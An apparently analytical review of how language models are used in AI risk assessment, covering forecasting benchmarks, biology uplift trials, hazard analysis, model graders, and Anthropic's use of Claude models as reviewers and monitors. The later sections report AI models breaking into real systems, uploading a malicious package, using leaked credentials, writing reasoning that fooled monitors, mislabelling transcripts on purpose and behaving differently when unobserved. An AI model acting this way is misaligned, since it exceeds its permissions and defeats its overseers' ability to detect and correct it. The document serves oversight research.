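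Even accurate simulated estimates might not persuade a regulator. Jackson and colleagues expect policymakers to trust them less than human judgement, and suggest combining the two. A company could run panels on several developers' models and save its experts' time for the questions on which the models disagree. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* proposes a similar division of labour for labelling text. Comparing models this way would have sent the question about the number of ransomware groups to the experts, because the two models' estimates were far apart. But it would have missed the misunderstanding about ransoms, because both models gave nearly the same wrong answer for the least capable AI system ($180,000 and $175,000).

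## Tests of judgement with known answers

A simulated panel can match a human panel and still be wrong, because the humans may be wrong. To test a model's judgement, researchers need questions with answers they can check. They have tested models on forecasting, practical laboratory knowledge, hazard analysis and grading unsafe answers, although for the last two they mostly compare the model with human opinion.

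### Forecasting against superforecasters

In ForecastBench, models and people estimate the probability of events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers in training. Software writes some of the questions from regularly updated data, such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The others come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus.

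Forecasters receive a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. The human benchmark is superforecasters, who have long records of unusually accurate forecasts.

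Language models have been catching up quickly with human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the median public forecast fell from second place, just behind superforecasters, to 22nd within a year. The institute's later *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put superforecasters 0.017 points ahead of the best models and projected that models would match them around November 2026.

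AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters about four months earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines several models' forecasts. If this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time.

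*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) made an earlier claim, with weaker support, that its system had equalled superforecasters on ForecastBench. The review *AI forecasting in 2026* points out that Alur and colleagues tested the system on two rounds of questions that had already been resolved, so its searches could have turned up the answers. They estimated that this affected 1.65% of search results.

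The July comparison avoids that problem, but its human baseline is old. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, on different questions from those given to today's models. It adjusts the scores for question difficulty but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that improving AI systems are being compared with a snapshot of human performance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

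A different objection, more important for AI risk, concerns ForecastBench's questions from prediction platforms, where forecasters are shown the current market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August 2026 had done worse than that price. None had reliably beaten it once Dominus allowed for the number of forecasters tested, though Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to doing so.

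A forecaster who copied the price would therefore have been very hard to beat. The questions generated by software have no price, but they have long records from which a model can work out how often something usually happens. The institute itself thinks this gives models an advantage. A company that wants to know how many criminal groups will use its next model has neither a price nor a long record.

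Guo (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four models, each from a different developer, forecast all 104 matches. None had a better Brier score than the betting market, and in 92% of matches all four picked the same result as most likely. Asking models from several developers may therefore not produce independent opinions, though football matches often have an obvious favourite and the models may have read the same news. After a wrong pick, the models admitted a mistake of their own in 36% to 86% of cases, depending on the model.

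### Why the scores reveal little about rare disasters

The institute regards the platform questions as a test of judgement about "novel, one-off events", but one-off events can have precedents. Each election happens only once, but forecasters have seen many others, whereas there is no known case of an AI system helping a cult start a pandemic.

Even if ForecastBench included such questions, Brier scores would hardly separate good forecasters from bad ones. If an event's true probability is *p* and a forecaster says *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². Only the second term depends on the forecaster. Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe in a given year is 0.2% and a forecaster says 2%. This tenfold overestimate adds (0.02 − 0.002)², or about 0.0003, to the expected score, roughly a fiftieth of the lead that superforecasters recently held over models.

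Someone who calls the same catastrophe impossible adds only 0.000004. This measure therefore penalises denial less than exaggeration, although a company that believed the catastrophe was impossible would take no precautions. Other scoring rules penalise denial more heavily, but researchers using any rule would need a very large number of rare events to tell whether the right figure was 0.2% or 2%.

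The results on ForecastBench are good evidence that a model can weigh news and base rates about as well as the best people. They make it reasonable to ask a model whether a rival will release a new system by March. They give much weaker support to a model's or a superforecaster's estimate of how likely that system is to cause a million deaths.

### Laboratory knowledge on paper and at the bench

The Virology Capabilities Test more closely matches what the virologist in the earlier example knows. Its questions are about troubleshooting laboratory work, and experts thought the answers would be hard to look up. Much of the knowledge it tests is relational tacit knowledge, which people in a laboratory tell one another but seldom publish.

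Novices do much better on this test with help from models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to language models scored 27.7%, while those with only the internet scored 5.1%. On a similar test about human pathogens, the scores were 41.3% and 10.4%. Across all the tests in the study, access to models roughly quadrupled the odds of a correct answer, and novices with access often came close to experts' accuracy or exceeded it.

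In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such help carries over to a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned half to use only the internet. The other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous content switched off. Participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The staff who assessed their work didn't know who had used a model.

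The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). People with models usually did somewhat better on individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant in the full group. Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled the tasks and estimated that models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further through the tasks they didn't finish, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

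The trial makes a very large benefit from the models of mid-2025 unlikely, but it doesn't show that they were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial also provides a rare check on human forecasts about AI risk. Before the results were known, specialists and superforecasters predicted that 12% of people would complete the core sequence without models and 27% with them. They overestimated success in both groups, by a factor of five in the group with models. Their forecast of the benefit may still have been right, because they expected models to multiply success by 2.25, and the trial's range for the core sequence runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

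### How both results can be true

This is partly because a written test can contain only knowledge that someone has put into words. An expert who turns a laboratory tip into a question and answer has made it explicit, however few people knew it before. A high score therefore shows that a model has a lot of relational knowledge, but not that it could pass on somatic knowledge, such as how steadily to hold an instrument, which a written test can't capture. Participants in both groups of the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show some of what text leaves out.

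The test also leaves out part of the work, because someone has already noticed that the experiment went wrong, picked out the relevant facts and described them in technical language. Hong and colleagues suggest that a novice may not know which follow-up question to ask, or may not recognise a wrong answer. In the trial, 40% of the people with models never gave them a picture of their work. Those who used models more did no better on the task the researchers examined, and people with models found them less useful by the last week than in the second.

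But somatic knowledge can't explain all of these results. Experts had expected growing cells to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. It was much easier than that, and 55% of people managed it without models and 69% with them. Models helped least on a task that depended heavily on working out the right sequences and materials, because they often got these wrong, even though this is largely explicit knowledge.

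This makes the trial less reassuring about current models, because it ended in August 2025 and newer models tend to give fewer wrong answers on paper. If the main obstacle had been people's manual skill, better models would have changed little. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

Others think that safety assessors have always relied too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who successfully carried out complex chemistry. Such a case shows that the need for tacit knowledge doesn't stop everyone, but not how many people it does stop, because those who give up rarely become case studies. The trial is better evidence of how many are stopped, though its participants were students paid by the hour, not people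 determined to cause harm.

### Anthropic's threshold for replacing specialists

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold at models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" whose scarcity now limits the development of new chemical and biological weapons. The policy describes a hypothetical team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. A model crosses the threshold if the team could use it to do the whole job, instead of having to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

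The threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" such attackers. Anthropic (2026) revised it in May, saying the new version better tracks the threat it has in mind, and applied it in a risk report in August. According to The Next Web's account of the report, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that a model substituting for a missing specialist is a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic now considers only that one. A model could, for instance, greatly speed up a team that already has its specialist.

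The word "functionally" makes the threshold about the task rather than what the model knows, much as Collins treats the robot cyclist. This is sensible for a safety threshold because an attacker wouldn't care whether the model's knowledge was really tacit, but it makes the threshold difficult to test. The novice trial helps little here because people with recent PhDs already have good practical skills. They lack a leading specialist's sense of which approaches are worth trying, and a model could give them that in words.

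Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 falls short of replacing rare experts, but described this conclusion as "much less clear" than for earlier models. It reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the public evidence for the Mythos 5.1 conclusion, pointed out that it depends heavily on evaluations that take a lot of human work. Anthropic therefore needs specialists to judge whether its models can replace them. A model that could replace them might also give good advice on biological risk, but it would itself be part of that risk.

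### Finding hazards

Safety engineers have methods for noticing risks that nobody has listed, which is a different task from estimating known ones. An influential method is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts draw the system as layers of controllers that give instructions to one another. They list the losses they want to avoid, the hazards that could lead to those losses and the instructions that could create each hazard, then write rules to prevent them.

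For every instruction, they ask whether harm could follow if a controller fails to give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time, or stops too soon. In the earlier example, the head of the release review, who can block a release, might fail to block a dangerous model, block an update that fixes a dangerous one, act after the model is already public, or lift the block before the fix works. With ten controllers giving five instructions each, there are 200 cases to consider. A model can easily do this work, which people find tedious.

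*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests models on real analyses by engineers and researchers, and reports that models can complete STPA tasks with a high degree of accuracy. This is useful evidence that models can follow the method, but weaker evidence that they can find what engineers overlook. If the engineers' analysis is the answer key, a model that finds a real hazard they missed will appear to have made a mistake.

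Models also introduce hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to carry out STPA. It found cases such as a model call that nobody logs, a report emailed with unresolved errors, and a system description that someone has altered to steer the result. A company that uses a model to look for hazards would have to add these to its list.

The company would most like to know how many real hazards a model finds and misses, and how many it invents, compared with a team of engineers who start from the same documents. Good counts seem to be scarce, but they wouldn't be hard to produce. For example, engineers might find 20 real hazards while a model lists 45. Reviewers who don't know where the hazards came from accept 18 of the model's and reject 27 as invented or trivial. If 12 of those 18 are also on the engineers' list, the two together have found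 26 real hazards.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed. The engineers found 12 of the model's 18, or two-thirds. If their 20 are likewise two-thirds of all the hazards, the total is 30. The two lists together contain 26 different hazards, so four are still missing. The true number is probably higher, because this calculation assumes that the two searches are independent, and both are likely to find the obvious hazards first. The method also can't count the hazards that matter here, which are the ones that appear in none of the documents.

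Past failures would make a better answer key. The Next Web reports that for eleven months Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on conversations with roughly 50,000 people who were rating its models through outside vendors. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the filters and the logging. Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a source of risk in its February 2026 risk report.

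Researchers could give a model the documents that existed before someone discovered the gap and see whether the model finds it. An analyst using STPA would certainly ask what happens if the filter fails to act. But the analyst would catch this failure only if the diagram included the vendors' platforms, and the people who wrote the February report left them out. A model working from the company's diagram would probably leave them out too.

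### Grading unsafe answers

Developers need to judge far more answers than experts can read, so they often have a model decide which ones are unsafe. Researchers check these model graders by comparing their verdicts with people's, again using kappa to measure agreement beyond chance. They also need to know how well people agree with one another, because a grader can't match all of them when they disagree.

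Model graders agree with ordinary annotators about as well as the annotators agree with one another. In *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), three trained annotators labelled 500 responses, and the majority vote of five models agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with one another. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), on a sample of 80, models agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another.

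The results with specialists are worse. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three experts in chemical and biological safety judge 50 conversations in which someone kept pressing a model for dangerous information. The experts agreed with one another much more than with the grader.

| | Who judged | Kappa among people | Kappa between model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Omni-SafetyBench* | Trained annotators | 0.84 | 0.82 |
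| *Chain of Risk* (final answers) | Annotators | 0.74 at most | 0.74 |
| Jin and colleagues | Chemical and biological safety experts | 0.71 | 0.52 |

These studies used different material and different graders, so the table can't prove that expertise explains the difference. Jin and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a current model might grade much better. *Omni-SafetyBench* compared one majority vote with another, which reduces the effect of individual mistakes on both sides.

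The grader in Jin and colleagues' study was also too generous, rating the conversations an average of 23.8 points safer than the experts did on a 100-point scale. The gap was 17 points for conversations the grader labelled safe and 40 points for those it labelled unsafe. Its ranking of the conversations was much closer to the experts' than its scores were, so Jin and colleagues use it only to compare models with each other. A company could use such a grader to check whether its new model is safer than its last one, but not whether the new model is safe enough.

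A high rate of agreement may be not much better than chance when most responses belong in one category. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), which concerns mental-health conversations, a model agreed with two specialists on 78% to 87% of responses, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39. Suppose a specialist and a model each call 85 of 100 responses harmful, and give the same label to 84 of the 100. Random labelling in those proportions would produce agreement on about 75. Kappa divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which gives (0.84 − 0.745)/(1 − 0.745), or 0.37. The model would label as harmless only seven of the 15 responses that the specialist considers harmless.

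Graders' accuracy also depends on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found graders generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit material such as violence. Almost anyone can recognise a violent threat, but a reader who doesn't know finance can mistake bad financial advice for good.

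### Where anyone can learn the right answer

Even perfect agreement with experts would not show that the experts are right. Jin and colleagues' experts judged text, and nobody could ethically test whether a dangerous answer worked. Like the model trained on the transcript reviewer's scores, a grader trained to match these experts would copy their mistakes, and doing so would raise its kappa. Hazard analysis has a similar weakness as long as reviewers decide by opinion which hazards are real.

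Forecasting is at the other extreme. Its questions resolve within weeks or months, so developers can find out which methods work and drop the others. This is probably one reason models have improved so steadily. Predicting scores on hacking tests, which simulated panels did fairly well, belongs here too. These tasks also come closest to Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition, so a company that wants to replace a person's judgement with a model's has the best case for starting with them.

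Between the two are judgements that someone could check with more time and work. Researchers could test graders, and the experts they learn from, by having technicians follow a model's advice on harmless laboratory problems. A trial like Hong and colleagues' could even help settle whether the virologist should have written 0.3 or 0.4, because it measures how far beginners get with and without a model. But their trial took eight weeks in the laboratory and another six months to report, which is too slow for the company in the example, since it wants to release its model in six weeks.

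## How developers and outside evaluators use models in risk assessment

A company with six weeks to decide relies on faster tests, the opinions of its own staff and, increasingly, reviews written by its own models. Anthropic has published a lot about how it does this, and according to The Next Web no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Most of the evidence therefore comes from one company, which decides what to publish and benefits from looking careful. Its documents can show that something happened, but not how common it is.

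### Asking the staff

In February 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether its best model, Claude Opus 4.6, could automate research, including research on AI itself. A model that could do this might speed up AI progress so much that nobody could control the risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives the model's results on two internal sets of research tasks. Opus 4.6 came close to the maximum on most tasks in one set, so that set could no longer measure improvement. It scored 0.613 on the other. That set's designer had judged that a score below 0.6 would show that a model was not as good as an entry-level researcher, so neither set could rule out that Opus 4.6 had reached that level.

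Anthropic then relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether the model would, more likely than not, be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months if it had better software around it. Anthropic reported that none of them thought so, and it rated the risk of catastrophe "very low".

The staff's reasons are close to what Collins would predict. They said the model had "raw power" but lacked taste, could not manage itself on a vague, week-long task, and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. The test scores did not show these weaknesses. The staff seem to have been less reliable at estimating how much the model raised their productivity, since their answers ranged from 30% to 700%.

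METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists several problems with the survey, including that its lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45% therefore had to choose the same answer as one who put it at zero. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, the published result would have been the same, and a 40% chance of having such a model within three months would hardly justify "very low".

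Anthropic directly contacted the five people who initially gave other answers. It reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges and had no reason to believe that anyone had applied strong pressure. But following up only the worrying answers can bias a survey even if everyone is honest. Suppose four of the 16 had misread the question, which led two to overrate the model and two to underrate it. Anthropic would have corrected only the two answers that overrated it.

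One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic had counted this person as saying that the model fell short, which METR (2026) called a significant issue in its original review. The survey's wording may also have encouraged people to play down the model, because the table with the main question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR doubted that staff can judge AI's effect on their work at all, because programmers had misjudged it in METR's own trial.

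METR also objected to the argument based on the survey, because progress could still accelerate dramatically without full automation if models ran every experiment and people chose only the direction of the research.

Yet METR agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a scientific field. Anthropic couldn't have had the evidence from public use when it released the model. METR's agreement therefore suggests that Anthropic's staff were right, but it doesn't suggest that a survey like this one is a good basis for the next decision.

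METR's suggested improvements are mostly standard good practice in expert elicitation, such as letting people give any percentage, surveying more people and wording the questions neutrally. An experienced facilitator would probably have insisted on them from the start. A company that cannot get useful answers from its own experts will also have trouble checking whether a model's answers match theirs.

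In April, Anthropic judged that its next model, Claude Mythos Preview, did not compress two years of AI progress into one year. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes this conclusion as less certain than it was for any earlier model.

By August Anthropic had a harder test, CoBench, which Zvi describes. A model has to find the root causes of problems that came up inside the company and have since been solved. Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably. Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and a stronger internal model, known only as Model 2, scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. It also used staff opinions and interviews, including one person's estimate that AI had sped up robotics research by 10%. Anthropic rated the risk low, but with less confidence than before.

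CoBench is better evidence than the survey because its questions have known answers and draw on the company's own history, which a public test can't. But someone had already noticed each problem and decided it was worth solving, so CoBench doesn't test whether a model can do that itself. Staff surveyed in February had named setting priorities as one of the model's weaknesses. The 85% threshold is also a judgement, much like the 0.6 threshold that Opus 4.6 passed six months earlier without changing Anthropic's conclusion.

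### Asking Claude to review the draft

Anthropic has also used its models as reviewers. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.7, it asked Mythos Preview to review a near-final draft of the alignment section of the system card, the report that accompanies a new model. This section covers whether the model behaves as its developers intend. Mythos Preview could also read relevant staff discussions on Slack. Anthropic printed the review in the card under the heading "Claude's review of this assessment".

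In a review quoted in *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, Mythos Preview wrote that the concerns that received "the most internal attention" were all disclosed. These included signs that Opus 4.7 could often tell when it was being tested and that it deceived people more when researchers suppressed this awareness. All Things How lists the reviewer's reservations: the team had worked under time pressure, some questions about this awareness remained open, and there was less evidence from internal use than for some earlier releases. Anthropic broadly agreed.

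The drafters presumably knew all of this already, so the review was more useful to outsiders, who could not otherwise have compared the card with what staff were telling one another.

The Next Web reports that Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code to review a draft of its August 2026 risk report. Anthropic asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. Mythos 5 first noted its conflict of interest as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models, and called the section it reviewed candid and largely faithful.

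Mythos 5 then criticised one part of the report as "more reassuring than the full record supports". The report relied on a mechanism for keeping certain material out of the training data, but this had failed repeatedly, and some tests had leaked in. Mythos 5 also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the incidents most informative about alignment, when it could have published an abstract version.

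Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first problems would have been worth covering in more detail if there had been more time. It published the report anyway, with the incident still redacted, so readers could learn of the problems from the review, but the problems remained.

Mythos 5 may not have needed much informal knowledge to make these criticisms. The same 186-page report describes the failures to exclude training data in another section, so a careful reader could have noticed the conflict. Models are well suited to this kind of checking. Mythos 5 needed access to the secret text to criticise the redaction, but it didn't need to know what people had said in conversation.

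Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web, Anthropic thought its written arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose the higher rating because it was uncertain. Mythos 5 added that the decision "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides, a remark that probably depended on conversation.

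Language models can read at least some informal expert talk, contrary to the simplest version of Collins and Thorne's argument. Gravitational-wave physicists did much of their talking in corridors, whereas AI developers type a lot of theirs, and a company can give a model access to those messages. The model still has no access to unrecorded conversations, and someone has to decide which channels it can read.

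Reading about a dispute is also easier than judging it. Mythos 5 reported that senior people disagreed, but the published remarks don't show whether it could tell whose opinion deserved more weight. Collins had trouble telling this from the physicists' emails. Still, the disagreement was important information, and employees might well have hesitated to tell the public that their bosses had argued.

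### Searching half a billion transcripts

No group of people could read everything that an AI company's models write. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests in which a model has to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

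Apparently neither staff nor automated monitors noticed the break-ins when they happened. Zvi reports that Anthropic went back through its records only after events at OpenAI. People therefore decided that there was something to look for, and models did much of the searching. Anthropic (2026) used an agentic search, run by a model, on about 141,000 transcripts that the company thought might involve internet access, and found three incidents.

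The search missed another set of transcripts from runs with internet access because of a mistake about which records to search, and using a model to search them did not make up for it. Anthropic found the missing transcripts in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, which had agreed to investigate. They contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, scanning them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Human reviewers spending five minutes on each flagged transcript would have needed about 770,000 hours, or more than 380 working years. Five minutes is optimistic, since each run in the four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of work by the model.

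The larger scan found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. This is encouraging, but a scan that missed half of all such incidents would still find four out of four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew about these four when it set up the scan, so finding them wasn't a very hard test.

Anthropic used a similar method to check the contractors' conversations that its biological-weapons filters had not screened. According to The Next Web, Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had typed in 133 million exchanges and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from people deliberately testing the safeguards, which left 62 others. Staff read those 62, plus 30 of the deliberate tests, and found a handful of conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

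Reading flagged transcripts reveals the model's false alarms but not the dangerous exchanges it missed, and reading a random sample of unflagged ones helps little. If staff read 3,000 unflagged exchanges and found nothing dangerous, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 was dangerous, which would still allow for up to about 133,000 dangerous exchanges among 133 million. Anthropic would learn more by asking specialists to write a few hundred realistic dangerous conversations, hiding them among the real ones and counting how many the model flagged. This would use a virologist's knowledge of what a dangerous question looks like without requiring her to read every exchange.

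For everyday monitoring, Anthropic has models check much of what Claude does inside the company. Zvi reports that a second stage reduces common false alarms by a factor of about 185, although in two cases it also removed most of the genuine alarms. Researchers then read about 50 cases a week.

At that rate, it would take 20 weeks to read as many transcripts as the reviewer in the earlier example had read. These researchers also mostly see cases that models have already flagged as strange, whereas most of her transcripts were ordinary. They may become good at dismissing false alarms without developing her sense of how a model usually behaves.

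### When the assessor shares the fault

A model that assesses another model may share its weaknesses, because the same company may have trained both on the same text with the same methods.

In the most serious of the four incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most people install Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Mythos 5 then used login details leaked by one of those systems to get into a security company's database. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that the internet was real.

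Anthropic tested new monitors that read models' reasoning after the fact. They caught the other incidents tested but missed this one, because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to classify the targets as simulated and find no real harm. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) had concluded that fooling monitors would be very hard for current models, but Mythos 5's explanation misled these monitors, perhaps unintentionally.

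Claude's repeated claim that the internet was a simulation had misled people too. Because of it, Anthropic's first account treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. Anthropic later regretted having relied "solely on what Claude said it believed". A plausible explanation can mislead any reader who starts with it, so the monitors' mistake doesn't prove that models share a special blind spot.

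In another experiment, Anthropic gave separate copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action without the earlier reasoning. These copies were much more likely to recognise when a system was real. The model could judge the evidence better when it hadn't just read a long argument for ignoring it. A company could give one assessor only the actions and their results, give another the reasoning as well, and have a person review the cases where the two disagree.

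Mistakes in training can make a model's reasoning even less trustworthy. If the system that rewards the model has access to its reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good. Zvi reports that Anthropic accidentally gave the reward system this access in 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5, and believes it made Mythos Preview harder to monitor. This would make both human and model assessors less reliable, because they read the same text.

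Mythos 5 also reviewed the August risk report. Anthropic later studied the incidents and described the model as an outlier for biased reasoning and recklessness. When researchers questioned it about the PyPI attack, it was more willing to admit possible harm if they told it that no outsider would see the answer. A review written for publication might therefore be milder than a private one. Anthropic could check this by asking for both and comparing them.

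Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) measured a simpler form of favouritism in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. Models such as GPT-4 tended to score their own summaries above others that people considered equally good, and the better a model could recognise its own writing, the stronger this preference was. Those models are now old, and summaries of news articles are very different from safety reports, but a developer that grades a new Claude with an older one should at least test for the same effect.

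Different models also often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer had more errors in common. The more accurate models made similar errors even when from different developers, so using another developer's model solves only part of the problem.

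*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects to Anthropic's methods because most of the evaluators came from the same family of models as the one they evaluated, and so may make the same mistakes. Suppose 100 transcripts contain serious misbehaviour and each of two reviewers misses ten of them. If their mistakes are independent, they will both miss the same transcript only about once. If they share eight of their ten mistakes, the second reviewer catches only two of the ten that the first missed, yet their agreement on the other transcripts will still look reassuring. The paper argues that some of Anthropic's conclusions are too confident, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

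A model reviewer might also give a wrong verdict on purpose. In simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, leading models sometimes mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened afterwards. The scenarios were artificial and high-stakes, so the results show that models can do this but not how often they would in ordinary grading. Human assessors can cheat too, but several people are less likely than several models to do so for the same reason.

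The problem extends to automated behavioural audits, which developers use to test a model in far more situations than people could act out. Researchers write short descriptions of situations, called seed instructions. An auditor model uses each one to stage a conversation or task with the tested model, and a judge model reads the transcript and scores the behaviour. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) includes the instructions for these roles. If the auditor, the judge and the tested model are all versions of Claude, they may all overlook the same thing.

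The incidents showed a more basic gap in Anthropic's choice of test situations. Its pre-release tests had not revealed behaviour this serious because they had never included a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution. More runs of the existing tests would not have helped. When Anthropic built such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Models could run the exercise at scale once someone had thought of it, but it took a real attack to prompt the idea.

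### Putting evaluators inside the companies

Developers have been giving models more of the work of risk assessment and giving more outsiders access to the process. When METR reviewed the February risk report, its staff received extra documents and could discuss them with Anthropic in a shared Slack channel. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it, and it requested no redactions.

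Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the danger from AI agents that companies use internally. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* (2026), METR could test internal models, read their reasoning and examine the companies' unpublished evidence. METR also evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release.

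Developers then began to embed outside evaluators in their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators station in banks. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations that test or study AI models: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

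| Arrangement | What evaluators can see | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's February report | Selected unpublished documents, answers to questions | Redactions, and a veto over publication |
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report* | Internal models with their reasoning, unpublished evidence | Which unpublished evidence METR may disclose |
| METR staff at Anthropic | Much of what an employee sees | Narrow redactions, no veto |
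| Assessors at OpenAI | Whatever falls within an agreed scope | Redaction of confidential information, requests for delay |

Developers need this because documents alone are not enough, and METR's earlier work gives some idea of what documents leave out. The published survey result looked complete until METR asked about it and learned that one person had never answered. In another review, METR's follow-up questions and interviews helped Anthropic notice that its staff had misunderstood one another about whether its training methods could make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Anthropic found the fourth break-in because it was preparing records for METR.

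In all these cases, contact between the two organisations exposed something that insiders had overlooked. The evaluators needed to be able to ask an awkward question and get an answer from the person who knew, but they did not need the decades that Collins spent with physicists.

Outside evaluators such as METR are useful partly because they are independent. When METR disagrees with a company, it can publish its disagreement and refuse to endorse the company's conclusion, and the company's staff know this when they answer METR's questions. A model could ask many of the same questions, probably faster. But no amount of tacit knowledge would make it independent of a developer that trained it and decides whether to run it, what it may read and what happens to its report.

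People may also still be better at thinking of attacks that nobody has listed. Zvi reports that a METR staff member who tried to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. Some of the known weaknesses are simple ways of switching the monitoring off. Neither Mythos 5 nor Model 2 mentioned these when Anthropic asked them to guess the most important weaknesses. This is reassuring if the models don't know about them, but it also suggests that the models would be poor at finding such gaps for a risk assessment. The models might instead have known and withheld the information, and their answers alone can't show whether they did.

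Employee-like access should help most with knowledge that only insiders have. Someone who attends meetings for six months can learn which test everyone privately distrusts and which worries people have stopped mentioning because nothing came of them. Collins acquired interactional expertise in a similar way.

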